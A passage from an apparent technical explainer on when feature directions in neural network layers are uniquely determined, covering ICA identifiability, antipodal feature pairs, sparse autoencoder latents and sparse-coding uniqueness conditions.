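Only products of two entries appear because a Gaussian variable has no nonzero cumulants beyond the second, so its direction affects only the covariance matrix of h. That matrix is a sum of the WⱼWⱼᵀ, weighted by the features' variances. For b to replace the Gaussian direction Wₙ, the covariance matrix must stay the same, and the other features can gain or lose Gaussian variance to offset the change. When some choice of weights makes the two sums equal, Wang and Seigal use those weights to build two models with the same distribution.

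Their smallest counterexample uses the directions from the proof above, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with b = (1, 2). The weights are −1, 2 and 2, so the sum has first entry −1 + 2 = 1, off-diagonal entry 2 and last entry 2 + 2 = 4, matching bbᵀ. To build the two models, let s₁ and s₂ be exponential variables and r₁ and r₂ standard Gaussian ones, all independent.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
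| Direction (1, 0) | s₁ | s₁ + r₁ |
| Direction (0, 1) | s₂ − r₁ + r₂ | s₂ |
| Gaussian feature's direction | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Gaussian feature | r₁ + r₂ | r₂ |
| First neuron, h₁ | s₁ + r₁ + r₂ | s₁ + r₁ + r₂ |
| Second neuron, h₂ | s₂ + 2r₂ | s₂ + 2r₂ |

The two models produce identical activation vectors, and the features within each model are independent. In the first model, r₁ and r₂ both appear in two features, but −r₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂ are independent because they are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian. An observer of h therefore can't tell whether the Gaussian feature points along (1, 1) or (1, 2).

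The trick relies on a feature that is partly Gaussian, here s₂ − r₁ + r₂. Forré shows that features whose strengths are never negative have no Gaussian part to split off. If the first two features were of this kind, a rival model could only move Gaussian variance away from the direction (1, 1) and add amounts α and β to the other two. A Gaussian feature along (1, 1) cancels out of h₁ − h₂, so it adds nothing to the variance of that difference. If the rival's new Gaussian feature has variance one, the rival's Gaussian parts would add α + β + (b₁ − b₂)². That sum must also be zero, so α and β are zero and b is collinear with (1, 1). Wang and Seigal's condition protects against the worst choice of distributions, and for strengths like those in the toy model the danger is smaller than the condition alone would suggest.

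The weights −1, 2 and 2 also show that the feature distributions can remain undetermined when no feature is Gaussian. If four non-Gaussian features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), adding independent Gaussian variables of variance 2 to the second and third features changes the distribution of h in exactly the same way as adding Gaussian variables of variance 1 to the first and fourth. The two resulting models have the same directions, as the theorem requires, and the same distribution of h, but different feature distributions. So with more features than dimensions, the distribution of h and the feature directions may not be enough to determine how each feature is distributed, let alone its value on a particular input.

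### How many directions a single Gaussian feature allows

Whether the span condition holds depends on W, but for most matrices the number of features decides it. Wang and Seigal prove that a generic W is identifiable whenever

n ≤ m(m − 1)/2.

"Generic" means that the exceptions satisfy certain polynomial equations, so a matrix with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being an exception. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 8,386,560 features, about 2,000 per dimension.

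Counting dimensions explains the limit. The symmetric m-by-m matrices form a space of dimension m(m + 1)/2. Within it, the matrices of the form bbᵀ make up an m-dimensional set, and the weighted sums of the n given matrices make up an n-dimensional one. These two sets can be expected to meet only at the n given matrices, where they must meet, until their dimensions add up to more than m(m + 1)/2, which happens when n exceeds m(m − 1)/2.

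When the number of features is one above the limit, identifiability depends on m. In four dimensions the limit is six features. For seven generic directions, the equations for b have exactly eight complex solutions up to scale, and seven of them are the feature directions themselves. Non-real solutions of real equations come in conjugate pairs, so the eighth solution must be real, and it is a rival direction for the Gaussian feature. The same parity argument works whenever m or m − 1 is divisible by 4, so in 4,096 dimensions a generic W with 8,386,561 features is no longer identifiable. For other m of at least six, whether W is still identifiable with one extra feature depends on W. With two extra features, every generic W is non-identifiable.

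This limit is a consequence of allowing a Gaussian feature. If there is none, the directions are unique for any n.

However, a trained network's directions are not random, and some regular arrangements are exceptions. If three feature directions lie in one plane, W fails the condition, regardless of how many dimensions and other features the layer has. The products of any three non-collinear directions in a plane generate those of every other direction in the plane, as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) did for (1, 2). The toy networks' three directions at 120° are an example. The failure matters only if one of the three features is the Gaussian one and Gaussian variance can be shifted between it and the others, so it would not have affected the toy networks. Wang and Seigal also show that identifiable matrices can be arbitrarily close to non-identifiable ones. The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0)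 and (1, 1, t) are identifiable for every non-zero t, but not for t = 0. A tiny t would probably help very little in practice.

### At most one model, but perhaps none

The theorem shows that if two models with independent features produce the same activation vectors, they have the same feature directions. It does not guarantee that such a model exists for a given layer. If none does, the theorem is still true but gives no information about that layer.

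For some layers, no model with independent features can generate the activation vectors, for any n. Suppose that a picture can contain a cat, a car or neither, each with probability one third, but never both, and that two neurons record these cases as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Cat and car look like perfectly good features, but the activation vector has only three possible values, and they don't lie on a line. A single feature would put every activation vector on one line. Two independent features along different lines, each taking at least two values, would produce at least four activation vectors. Gaussian noise would spread the values out continuously.

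An ICA algorithm run on these data would probably still return some directions, but the theorem would give no reason to think they are correct. The theorem also doesn't compare a model whose features are independent with one whose features are dependent. Anyone willing to accept dependent features can always describe the same layer in other ways, such as by treating each neuron as a feature.

If independent, non-Gaussian features along different lines generate the activation vectors, perhaps with Gaussian noise, then the feature directions are unique and give a canonical feature basis. The features don't have to be few or sparse. But the uniqueness comes entirely from the assumption that the features are independent, which has to be checked against real activations.

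### Exact distributions and finite data

The theorem also assumes that the distribution of h is known exactly. In practice, two models can have distributions too similar to tell apart with any realistic number of activation vectors. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014), in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, studied this problem for Gaussian sources with a small non-Gaussian contamination, which may shrink as the number of samples N grows. If it shrinks at the rate 1/√N or faster, their results suggest that the data determine only the product WWᵀ, which the covariance matrix already gives. The uniqueness theorem still holds for any fixed contamination, however small, but sources closer to Gaussian need a larger sample before their non-Gaussian shape helps identify the feature directions.

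In the cumulant argument, the order needed to separate two rival models grew with the number of features, and high-order cumulants are hard to estimate because a few extreme samples dominate them. Podosinnikova and colleagues avoid even fourth cumulants. They weight every sample by exp(t·h) for some vector t and compute the covariance matrix of the weighted data. This weighting shifts the mean of a Gaussian source without changing its variance, but it generally changes the variance of a non-Gaussian source. Each t therefore gives a different weighted sum of the same matrices WⱼWⱼᵀ, and an optimisation procedure tries to recover the individual matrices from enough of these sums. Podosinnikova and colleagues say that this needs fewer samples than methods based on fourth cumulants.

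They can guarantee recovery for far fewer features than are identifiable. For directions drawn at random, they prove that the procedure recovers a direction with high probability when n is below roughly 2m log m, and they conjecture from experiments that it works up to about m²/4. In 4,096 dimensions, these limits are about 68,000 and 4.2 million features. They also assume that the matrices WⱼWⱼᵀ are linearly independent, which is impossible with more than m(m + 1)/2 features, or 8,390,656 in this case. Nine million independent, non-Gaussian features along different lines would still have unique directions, but the procedure could not find them, even with unlimited data.

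## Features that share a line

The uniqueness theorem requires that no two feature directions lie on the same line. Toy networks often break this condition because training tends to produce antipodal pairs, which are pairs of features with exactly opposite directions.

### Pairs, pentagons and other shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the other three got none. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs, and the fifth still had no direction. At 90% sparsity, all five had directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

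In the smallest case, with two features and one dimension, the natural choices are W = [1, 0] and W = [0, 1], which each drop a feature, and W = [1, −1], which keeps both. Keeping both fails when both features are active at full strength, since 1 − 1 = 0, but it still works well when the features are sparse. Suppose the features are equally important. If the network drops one and outputs its average instead, the expected loss is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. If it keeps both with zero bias, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected loss is p²/3. At p = 0.2, the loss is about 0.057 for dropping a feature and 0.013 for keeping both. Of these two options, keeping both has the lower loss when p is below 4/7.

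Larger networks form pairs too. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed close to ½ over a wide range of sparsity, and the features came in antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. In an antipodal pair this is 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and in a triangle it is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The trained features clustered at a few such fractions, each belonging to a regular shape. An arrangement meets the theorem's condition if it has as many lines as features.

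| Arrangement | Dimensions | Features | Share of a dimension | Lines | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | Broken |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 3 | Met |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 5 | Met |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 4 | Met |
| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 3/8 | 8 | Met |
| Triangle with a perpendicular pair | 3 | 5 | 2/3 and 1/2 | 4 | Broken |
| Pentagon with a perpendicular pair | 3 | 7 | 2/5 and 1/2 | 6 | Broken |
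| Octahedron (three perpendicular pairs) | 3 | 6 | 1/2 | 3 | Broken |

Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues note that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping directions where the ReLU model forms small shapes.

### Two features, one source

If W₂ = −W₁, the pair contributes

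x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ = (x₁ − x₂)W₁

to the activation vector. The two strengths affect h only through their difference, so ICA counts one source, s = x₁ − x₂, which can be negative even though neither feature can. Forré calls this a true ambiguity and removes it before stating any uniqueness result, by merging all features on the same line into one. The merged sources are still independent and, by Cramér's theorem, still non-Gaussian. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies to the merged model. It fixes the line that the pair shares, and the pair does no harm to the uniqueness of the other lines.

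Merging features that share a line into one source can remove the overcompleteness. Four features in two antipodal pairs on a plane become two sources in two dimensions, and if the two lines are known, the difference between the features in each pair can be solved for exactly. Similarly, 60 features stored as antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions become 30 sources. Such a layer is in superposition by Elhage and colleagues' definition, but it is an ordinary ICA problem with as many observed signals as sources.

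Merging two features into one source can also remove the dependence between them. When Elhage and colleagues made features mutually exclusive, so that at most one was active at a time, the networks tended to give them opposite directions. In the earlier example, a picture contains a cat, a car or neither, but never both. No model with independent features fits the activation vectors if the cat and car directions are perpendicular. But if the directions are opposite, the activation vectors are W₁, −W₁ and zero, and a single source with the values 1, −1 and 0 accounts for them. This source has to be independent of the layer's other sources, but cat and car no longer have to be independent of each other.

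Features that point the same way merge into a sum. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension, in a network without biases. At low sparsity, when both features are important, both weights can end up near 1/√2 even though the features are uncorrelated. Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of merging with features that always switch on together. When there was room for only one, the network stored (a + b)/√2 and ignored (a − b)/√2. If a and b were the cat and car features, the layer would contain only cat+car, and ICA would correctly return a single direction for it, even though cat+car is a mixture of two features in the pictures.

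### When both features of a pair are active

Suppose two toy features form an antipodal pair and each is active on 20% of inputs, independently of the other. Neither is active on 0.8² = 64% of inputs, exactly one is active on 32%, and both are active on 4%. Of the 36% of inputs where at least one is active, both are active on about 11%.

An SAE's latents usually can't be negative, so it may use two latents for the pair. One has direction W₁ and equals s when s is positive, and the other has direction −W₁ and equals −s when s is negative. Both directions are then correct, and so are the values when only one feature is active. But if the strengths are 0.7 and 0.4, the latents are 0.3 and 0. Each value is too low by the smaller of the two strengths, which averages ⅓ when both features are active, compared with an average strength of ½ for an active feature. No decoder given only h can reliably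 correct this, because strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 produce the same activation vector as 0.3 and 0.

For two yes-or-no features stored as an antipodal pair, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while separate latents for positive and negative values of s explain 75% at p = 0.2 and approach 100% as p falls.

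An SAE may not represent both ends of the line properly, and an evaluation that ignores the sign would miss this. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes SAEs trained on data with known features. The latent that best matched one feature had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997 with it, but never fired when that feature was active. The latent pointed the opposite way and fired every time the other feature in the antipodal pair was active. Across two SAEs, five such pairs accounted for every feature whose matched latent had no causal effect. A comparison that ignores the sign tests only whether the SAE has found the line, which is all that ICA guarantees, but a latent must also have the right sign to detect a particular feature.

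### How many features are on a line

If feature strengths can't be negative and s takes both signs, there must be at least two features on the line. The requirement that strengths be non-negative has to come from somewhere other than the data, because one signed feature with the distribution of s gives exactly the same activation vectors.

At p = 0.2, the density of the non-zero values of s is 0.16 + 0.04(1 − |s|), which peaks slightly in the middle. A single signed feature with active strengths uniform between −1 and 1 would have a flat density, so someone who knew that all active strengths were uniform could infer from the peak that the line held more than one feature. The ICA model doesn't assume uniform strengths, so a single feature with a peaked distribution is just as acceptable.

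Non-negativity also loses its force if the layer may add a constant vector to every activation vector, as the decoders of most SAEs do. Then W₁s can be rewritten as W₁(s + 1) − W₁, and s + 1 is never negative. For two yes-or-no features there is a further alternative that needs no constant:

x₁ − x₂ = (1 − x₂) − (1 − x₁).

If x₁ means that a picture contains a cat and x₂ that it contains a car, the right-hand side describes the same layer with the features "no car" and "no cat". When cats and cars each appear in 20% of pictures, these alternative features are each active on 80%. The distribution of h is the same under both descriptions, though most people would prefer the sparser one. The number of features can also be ambiguous when they point the same way. A source with the values 0, 1 and 2 on 64%, 32% and 4% of inputs could be one graded feature or the sum of two independent yes-or-no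 features with p = 0.2.

The number of latents on a line isn't a reliable count of its features either. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out how an ideal SAE with non-negative latents would represent data on a single line. When the penalty on activity is small, the decoder's constant sits at the median of the data, and the latents measure distances from it. One latent is enough if more than half of the data lie at an extreme value, such as zero for a feature that is never negative. Otherwise the SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. The antipodal pair at p = 0.2 gets two, because its median, zero, lies in the middle of its range. But a single toy feature that is active on 80% of inputs also gets two, because its median is 0.375 and the SAE uses one latent for values above that and the other for values below it.

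At best, ICA can identify a canonical set of lines in a layer. It can't determine whether "French" at one end of a line and "source code" at the other are two features or the extremes of one. Moving h along the line doesn't settle this, since increasing x₁ and decreasing x₂ by the same amount change h in the same way. Evidence for two features has to come from outside the distribution of h, for example from later layers. In the toy network, each end of the line activates a separate output, and the ReLU sets that output to zero when h is at the other end.

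### Features without a direction

Features whose column of W is zero have no line, and Forré's procedure deletes them before merging the rest. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions and five equally important features. Four of the features were active on 5% of inputs, and the activity rate of the fifth varied. The five directions normally formed a pentagon. When the fifth feature became roughly 2.5 times rarer than the others, its direction shrank to zero and the other four formed two antipodal pairs. Because each pair shares a line, the number of sources that ICA could find fell from five to two, although the network had lost only one feature.

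A detector trained on h may predict a missing feature better than chance if that feature is correlated with the stored ones. For example, if a layer stores "this text has accented letters" but not "this text is in French", a detector could still guess fairly well whether the text is in French. Successful detection is therefore weak evidence that a feature has its own direction.

### Near-opposite latents in language models

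A language model's true feature directions are unknown, so the available evidence on how often they are nearly opposite comes from SAE latents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens (words or word fragments), using SAEs trained on the language models Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. For each latent, they looked for a partner with nearly opposite encoder weights and decoder direction, and multiplied the encoder and decoder cosine similarities. A product close to 1 indicates an antipodal pair. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and rarer latents tended to score lower.

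Such frequently active latents are a small minority. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 latents that promote or suppress words starting with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the frequently active latents, which implies that only about a hundred of more than 15,000 latents were frequently active. Near-opposite directions therefore seem typical of frequently active latents, with no sign that they are common among the rest.

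The activity rates are compatible with pairs like those in the toy model. At p = 0.2, each of the two latents for an antipodal pair would be active on 18% of inputs. But Sun and colleagues think that the SAE uses two latents to represent one line, and in some cases the line clearly represents a single quantity. The combined activity of one pair closely follows the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Another pair looks more like two features. In one text, one latent seemed to track facts about casinos and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, they seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Pushing the activations towards one end of such lines could steer the model's output towards the concept that the latent had tracked in that text. When an AI judge compared the output with examples from the same text, it found 2% to 5% of cases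 unclear, but with examples from other texts this rose to between 53% and 80%. If these latents represent features, their meaning seems to depend on the context.

The lines are probably not artefacts of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the frequently active latents and trained a new SAE on what was left, almost no frequently active latents appeared. The division of each line into two latents could still be an artefact. According to Dorrell, Sun and colleagues also found that the antipodal pairs disappear when latents can be negative as well as positive, but this would happen whether a line represented one signed quantity or two opposite features. Sun and colleagues caution that they could explain fewer than half of the frequently active latents, and that these latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses.

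## What sparsity adds

Knowing every feature direction isn't enough to determine which features are active on a particular input, because many lists of strengths x produce the same activation vector h, as with three speakers and two microphones. Sparsity can help because there may be only one such list with few active features. Under stronger conditions, sparsity can also make the directions themselves unique, even if the features aren't independent.

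### Reading strengths from a pentagon

Take the pentagon that toy networks often form, with five directions of length one at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. No two of them are collinear, so if the features are independent and non-Gaussian, all five directions are identifiable. Now let features 1 and 3 both be active at strength 1. Their sum is

W₁ + W₃ = 2 cos 72° · W₂ ≈ 0.618 W₂,

which is exactly the activation vector for feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. Anyone who prefers the explanation with the fewest active features will choose feature 2 and be wrong.

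Unequal strengths are ambiguous too, and strengths that vary continuously are usually unequal. Suppose feature 1 is active at 0.8 and feature 3 at 0.5. The same h results from feature 1 at 0.30 with feature 2 at 0.31, and from feature 2 at 0.79 with feature 5 at 0.49. All three explanations use two features with strengths between 0 and 1.

The usual sparse coding penalty favours the smallest total strength, so it would pick features 1 and 2. If strengths are uniform and all features are equally common, that pair is the least likely of the three explanations. Combinations of two directions 72° apart are spread over a parallelogram of area sin 72° ≈ 0.95, while combinations of two directions 144° apart are concentrated in an area of sin 144° ≈ 0.59. Given that exactly two features are active, the probability is about 24% for features 1 and 2 and about 38% for each of the other two pairs. Even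 someone who knew W and the distribution of the strengths would choose the wrong pair for this activation vector most of the time.

How much this matters depends on the activity rate p. At p = 0.1, exactly one of the five features is active on about 33% of inputs, and the smallest-total rule gives the right answer on those inputs. Two or more are active on about 8%.

### When a sparse code is unique

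Suppose that at most k features are active at once, and that two different lists of strengths, x and x′, both fit h. Then W(x − x′) = 0, and x − x′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of at most 2k feature directions is linearly dependent. If every 2k columns of W are linearly independent, no such pair exists, and the k-sparse explanation of h is unique. Conversely, if some 2k columns are dependent, splitting the dependence into two halves gives two k-sparse explanations of a single h. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this requirement the spark condition and take it from compressed sensing.

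For k = 1, the spark condition requires that no direction is zero and no two are collinear. The condition is stricter for larger k, and 2k can't exceed m because m dimensions contain at most m linearly independent vectors. The pentagon therefore satisfies it for k = 1 but not for k = 2. An antipodal pair fails even for k = 1, because the condition allows negative strengths. If strengths can't be negative and only one of the pair is active at a time, the sign along their shared line still identifies the active one.

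In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on a 768-dimensional layer of the language model Pythia-160M. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show that almost every matrix satisfies the spark condition when 2k is at most m. If the Pythia layer really had 4,096 features, then for typical directions any code with up to 384 active features would be unique.

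That number is far too optimistic in practice. Two directions 5° apart are linearly independent, but replacing one with the other at strength 1 moves h by only 0.09, which a little noise could hide. Checking the condition for a given W is also NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

A cruder guarantee is easy to compute. Scale all directions to length one, and let the coherence μ be the largest absolute overlap |Wᵢ·Wⱼ| between two different directions. Then k-sparse codes are unique if

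k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To see why, suppose that Wz = 0 for some z with s non-zero entries, and let zᵢ be the entry largest in absolute value. Taking the inner product with Wᵢ shows that zᵢ must cancel the sum of the other entries weighted by their overlaps with Wᵢ. This sum is at most (s − 1)μ|zᵢ| in absolute value, so s is at least 1 + 1/μ. Any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ directions is therefore linearly independent, and the spark condition holds if 2k is below 1 + 1/μ.

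The largest overlap in the pentagon is 0.809 in absolute value, which gives k < 1.12 and again allows one active feature. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0325 by the Welch bound from the discussion of interference. The guarantee would therefore cover at most 15 active features even in an ideal arrangement, far fewer than 40. In a random arrangement, the largest of the 8.4 million overlaps would be about 0.19, and the guarantee would cover only three.

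The coherence bound is weak because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that all of them add up in the same direction. With random directions, most overlaps are much smaller and partly cancel. For many kinds of random matrix, it is enough to meet the compressed-sensing condition mentioned earlier, m ≥ C k log(n/k), where C is a constant. For the layer above, k log(n/k) is 40 × ln(102.4), or about 185, so 768 dimensions are enough if C is no larger than about 4.1. The formula leaves C unspecified, but it implies that for a fixed ratio of features to dimensions, the permitted number of active features grows in proportion to m, whereas the coherence bound can never guarantee many more than √m/2 when n is much larger than m.

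Behind such guarantees is a version of the spark condition that takes noise into account, the restricted isometry property. It requires a small δ such that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. The spark condition requires only that Wz isn't zero when z has at most 2k non-zero entries, while this one keeps it well away from zero, so that two different sparse codes can't produce nearly the same activation vector.

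The directions in a trained network or SAE aren't random, however, and may not have this property. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries (sets of learned directions), any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activation vectors just as accurately but selects different active latents on some inputs. Two researchers could therefore agree on every direction and still disagree about which features are active. To address this, Nelson and colleagues require the property only for the combined active latents of any two inputs that actually occur, which is a weaker condition than requiring it for every possible combination.

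### What the data reveal about a feature's distribution

How often a feature is active, and how strongly, is a question about its distribution, which one might know without being able to read its strength on any single input. Forré's theorem for non-Gaussian features settles this only in part. Suppose two models with independent features produce the same h, and let φ and φ′ be the characteristic functions of a feature and its counterpart. Then, for t near zero,

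φ′(λt) = φ(t) exp(g(t)),

where λ accounts for the arbitrary scale and g is some polynomial. If the feature directions are all linearly independent, which requires n ≤ m, Forré proves that g has degree at most two, so the two distributions can differ only by a shift, a change of scale and some added Gaussian noise. The proof doesn't extend to the overcomplete case. A polynomial of degree three, for example, would allow the third cumulants of a feature and its counterpart to differ even after rescaling.

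A sparse feature is exactly zero on a positive share of inputs. A variable with an independent Gaussian part takes any given value with probability zero, so a sparse feature can't have such a part, even if its strengths can be negative. If no feature in either model has a Gaussian part, a polynomial of degree two can only be a shift, but the zeros alone don't exclude polynomials of higher degree.

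If the strengths are also bounded in both models, as in the toy model, the higher-degree terms in g disappear. The characteristic function of a bounded variable extends to complex t and grows at most exponentially in |t|. Since exp(g(t)) is never zero, φ(t) and φ′(λt) have the same zeros. By Hadamard's factorisation theorem, two functions with this growth and the same zeros differ only by a factor exp(a + bt), which here must correspond to a shift of the variable. Setting the "inactive" value to zero removes the shift. So when the toy directions lie on different lines, h determines each feature's distribution up to scale, including its activity rate, although it may not determine any feature's strength on a given input.

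### Unique directions without independence

So far, sparsity has helped determine x, while independence has determined W. Hillar and Sommer ask whether sparsity can also replace independence in determining W. If W generates a set of activation vectors, each with at most k active features, could a different matrix W′ with the same number of columns reproduce all of them under the same limit?

For k = 1, every activation vector lies along one feature direction. If each of the n features is active at least once, the rival must have a column along each of these n directions. It has only n columns, so each one lies along a different feature direction. This covers the earlier layer with perpendicular directions for cats and cars that never appear together. No ICA model fits that layer, but with one active feature at a time, cat and car are the only possible directions, because the pair cat+car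 and cat−car would need two active features to describe a picture of a cat.

With k = 2, the activation vectors for inputs with features 1 and 2 active fill a plane, and those for inputs with features 1 and 3 active fill another. Under the rival, activation vectors must lie in planes spanned by two of its columns. Given enough activation vectors, each original plane must coincide with one of the rival's planes. By the spark condition, the two original planes meet only in the line of W₁, so the rival must have a column on that line. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer repeat the argument, reducing the dimension by one each time until only lines remain.

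Their simplest sampling scheme uses k + 1 activation vectors for each possible combination of k features, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 as in the toy model. The directions are unique with probability one if W satisfies the spark condition. Five features with two active at a time have ten combinations, so 30 activation vectors are enough if the layer has at least four dimensions. But 4,096 features with 40 active at a time have about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, far more than any dataset could contain.

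Garfinkle and Hillar show that most combinations are unnecessary. The essential requirement is that, for each feature, the combinations that contain it have no other feature in common. To see why, suppose feature 2 is active whenever feature 1 is. Then

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ = x₁(W₁ + W₂) + (x₂ − x₁)W₂,

and the description on the right never uses more active features than the one on the left. W₁ and W₁ + W₂ are then equally good directions for feature 1. An input on which feature 1 is active without feature 2 breaks the tie, because the second description would need two active features where the first needs one.

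A few well-chosen combinations can meet this requirement. For example, 4,096 features could be arranged in a 64-by-64 grid, with the features in each row active together on some inputs and the features in each column active together on others. Each feature is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so these 128 combinations are enough. The theorem also requires every feature to belong to the same number of combinations, which is two in the grid. Whether real data contain suitable combinations depends on how features occur together.

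The spark condition also becomes weaker, because it has to hold only for the directions in any two of the chosen combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six features in five dimensions. The first five directions are perpendicular to each other, and the sixth is W₆ = W₁ + W₃ + W₅. W₁, W₃, W₅ and W₆ are linearly dependent, so W fails the full condition for k = 2. But if only neighbouring features are active together, counting 6 and 1 as neighbours, no two of the six possible pairs together include all four of these directions, and the directions in W are still unique.

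The proof needs a very large number of activation vectors per combination, more than (k − 1) times the number of ways to choose k features from n. This is because the rival may spread the vectors from one true combination across many of its own combinations, and only this many vectors guarantee that enough of them end up in the same one. Garfinkle and Hillar report that a fraction of the proven number was usually enough in small simulations, but how many are necessary is an open problem. Identifiability assumes unlimited data, so it depends only on the range of combinations, not on the number of vectors in each.

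Hillar and Sommer describe an image experiment that suggests this kind of uniqueness can hold outside artificial data. Sparse coding of small patches of natural photographs typically finds directions that look like short edges. The experimenters used random weighted sums to compress the patches to half their size, and sparse coding of the compressed data found directions that looked like noise. But when they correlated the strengths of these directions with the original patches, the edges reappeared. So learned directions can look meaningless even though their strengths correspond to recognisable features.

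### Independence and sparsity compared

Both routes lead to directions that are unique up to order and scale, but from different premises.

| | Independence (ICA) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Jointly independent, none Gaussian | At most k active on any input; may be dependent |
| Directions | No two collinear | Every 2k linearly independent, or a weaker condition on the combinations that occur |
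| Dimensions | At least two for more than one feature | Usually at least 2k |
| Combinations of active features | No separate requirement | For each feature, the combinations containing it share no other feature |
| Noise | Gaussian, of any size and covariance | Of any kind, but small |
| Rivals that the theorem excludes | All with independent, non-Gaussian features, whatever their number | Those with at most k active features and no more than n in total |
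| Conclusion about W | Exactly unique | Exactly unique without noise; otherwise unique up to an error proportional to the noise |
| Strengths on each input | Generally not unique when n exceeds m | Unique without noise under the spark condition |

No layer can strictly satisfy both sets of premises if k is smaller than n. Under a limit of k active features, once k are active the rest must be off, so the features are dependent. In a large layer the conflict is negligible. If an average of 40 out of 4,096 independent features are active at a time, fewer than one activation vector in 10¹³ has more than 100 active features. For generic directions in 768 dimensions, k = 100 is well within the limit of the spark condition, so both routes support the same W.

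Sparsity and ICA give different results in smaller or more crowded layers. On the pentagon with independent features, two features are sometimes active at once, so k must be at least 2. But any two non-collinear directions in a plane can reproduce every activation vector using two active features, so sparsity rules out almost no candidate sets of directions, while ICA still identifies all five. Cat and car features that never occur together are not independent, so ICA no longer guarantees the right directions, but sparsity can identify them.

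The sparsity route also requires someone to choose k and to limit the number of directions. ICA determines n from the distribution of h, whereas sparsity shows only that any alternative with at most k active features needs at least n directions. Without an upper limit, one could give every activation vector its own direction and explain each with a single active feature. Or one could add just one direction, for "red ball", to those for "red" and "ball", and describe pictures of red balls with one active feature instead of two.

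If the limit on the number of directions is slightly too high, a rival can miss only some of the true ones. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if every feature belongs to r combinations, each extra direction lets a rival miss at most r − 1 true directions, as long as there aren't too many extra directions. In the 64-by-64 grid, a rival with 100 extra directions must still contain at least 3,996 of the 4,096 true ones. If the combinations are runs of 40 neighbouring features in a circle, each feature belongs to 40 of them, and the guarantee with 100 extra directions falls to 196.

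## Whether real features are independent

The uniqueness theorem of ICA excludes rival sets of directions because the rival features would depend on each other. If dependent features are acceptable, the theorem excludes nothing. For any invertible n-by-n matrix M,

Wx = (WM)(M⁻¹x),

so the features M⁻¹x with the directions WM produce exactly the same activation vectors as the features x with the directions W. Independence would limit M to reordering and rescaling, but without it every M is admissible. As long as the columns of W span the activation space, some M turns W into any other m-by-n matrix whose columns span it, so the data would give no reason to prefer one set of directions to another. Sparsity can take over this role only if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and many ordinary concepts don't.

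### Animals and dogs

Suppose that a layer has a yes-or-no feature "animal" (A) with direction a, which is active on 10% of inputs. It also has a yes-or-no feature "dog" (B) with direction b, which is active on 30% of the inputs with an animal and never without one. The activation vector is then zero on 90% of inputs, a on 7% and a + b on 3%. But

Aa + Bb = (A − B)a + B(a + b),

so the features "animal but not dog", with direction a, and "dog", with direction a + b, fit equally well. The table compares the two descriptions. Mutual information measures how many bits one feature reveals about the other, and it is zero only if they are independent.

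| | "Animal" and "dog" | "Animal but not dog" and "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | a and b | a and a + b |
| Activity rates | 10% and 3% | 7% and 3% |
| Active features per input | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Mutual information | 0.106 bits | 0.003 bits |

The rival description is sparser and much closer to independence, and no other pair of directions comes closer. The activation vector has only three possible values. If one feature takes a different value on each, it determines the other feature completely, so their mutual information is at least 0.19 bits. Otherwise, each feature has the same value on two of the three. Besides the two pairs in the table, the only such pair is "animal" with "animal but not dog", at 0.28 bits.

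The gap grows as the features become rarer. If animals appeared on 1% of inputs and the same share of them were dogs, the mutual information would be 0.021 bits for "animal" and "dog" and 0.00003 bits for the rival pair. Two rare features that never occur together are almost independent, since they would hardly ever occur together even if they were fully independent. A child feature always occurs with its parent, so the two are far from independent however rare they are.

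### Feature absorption

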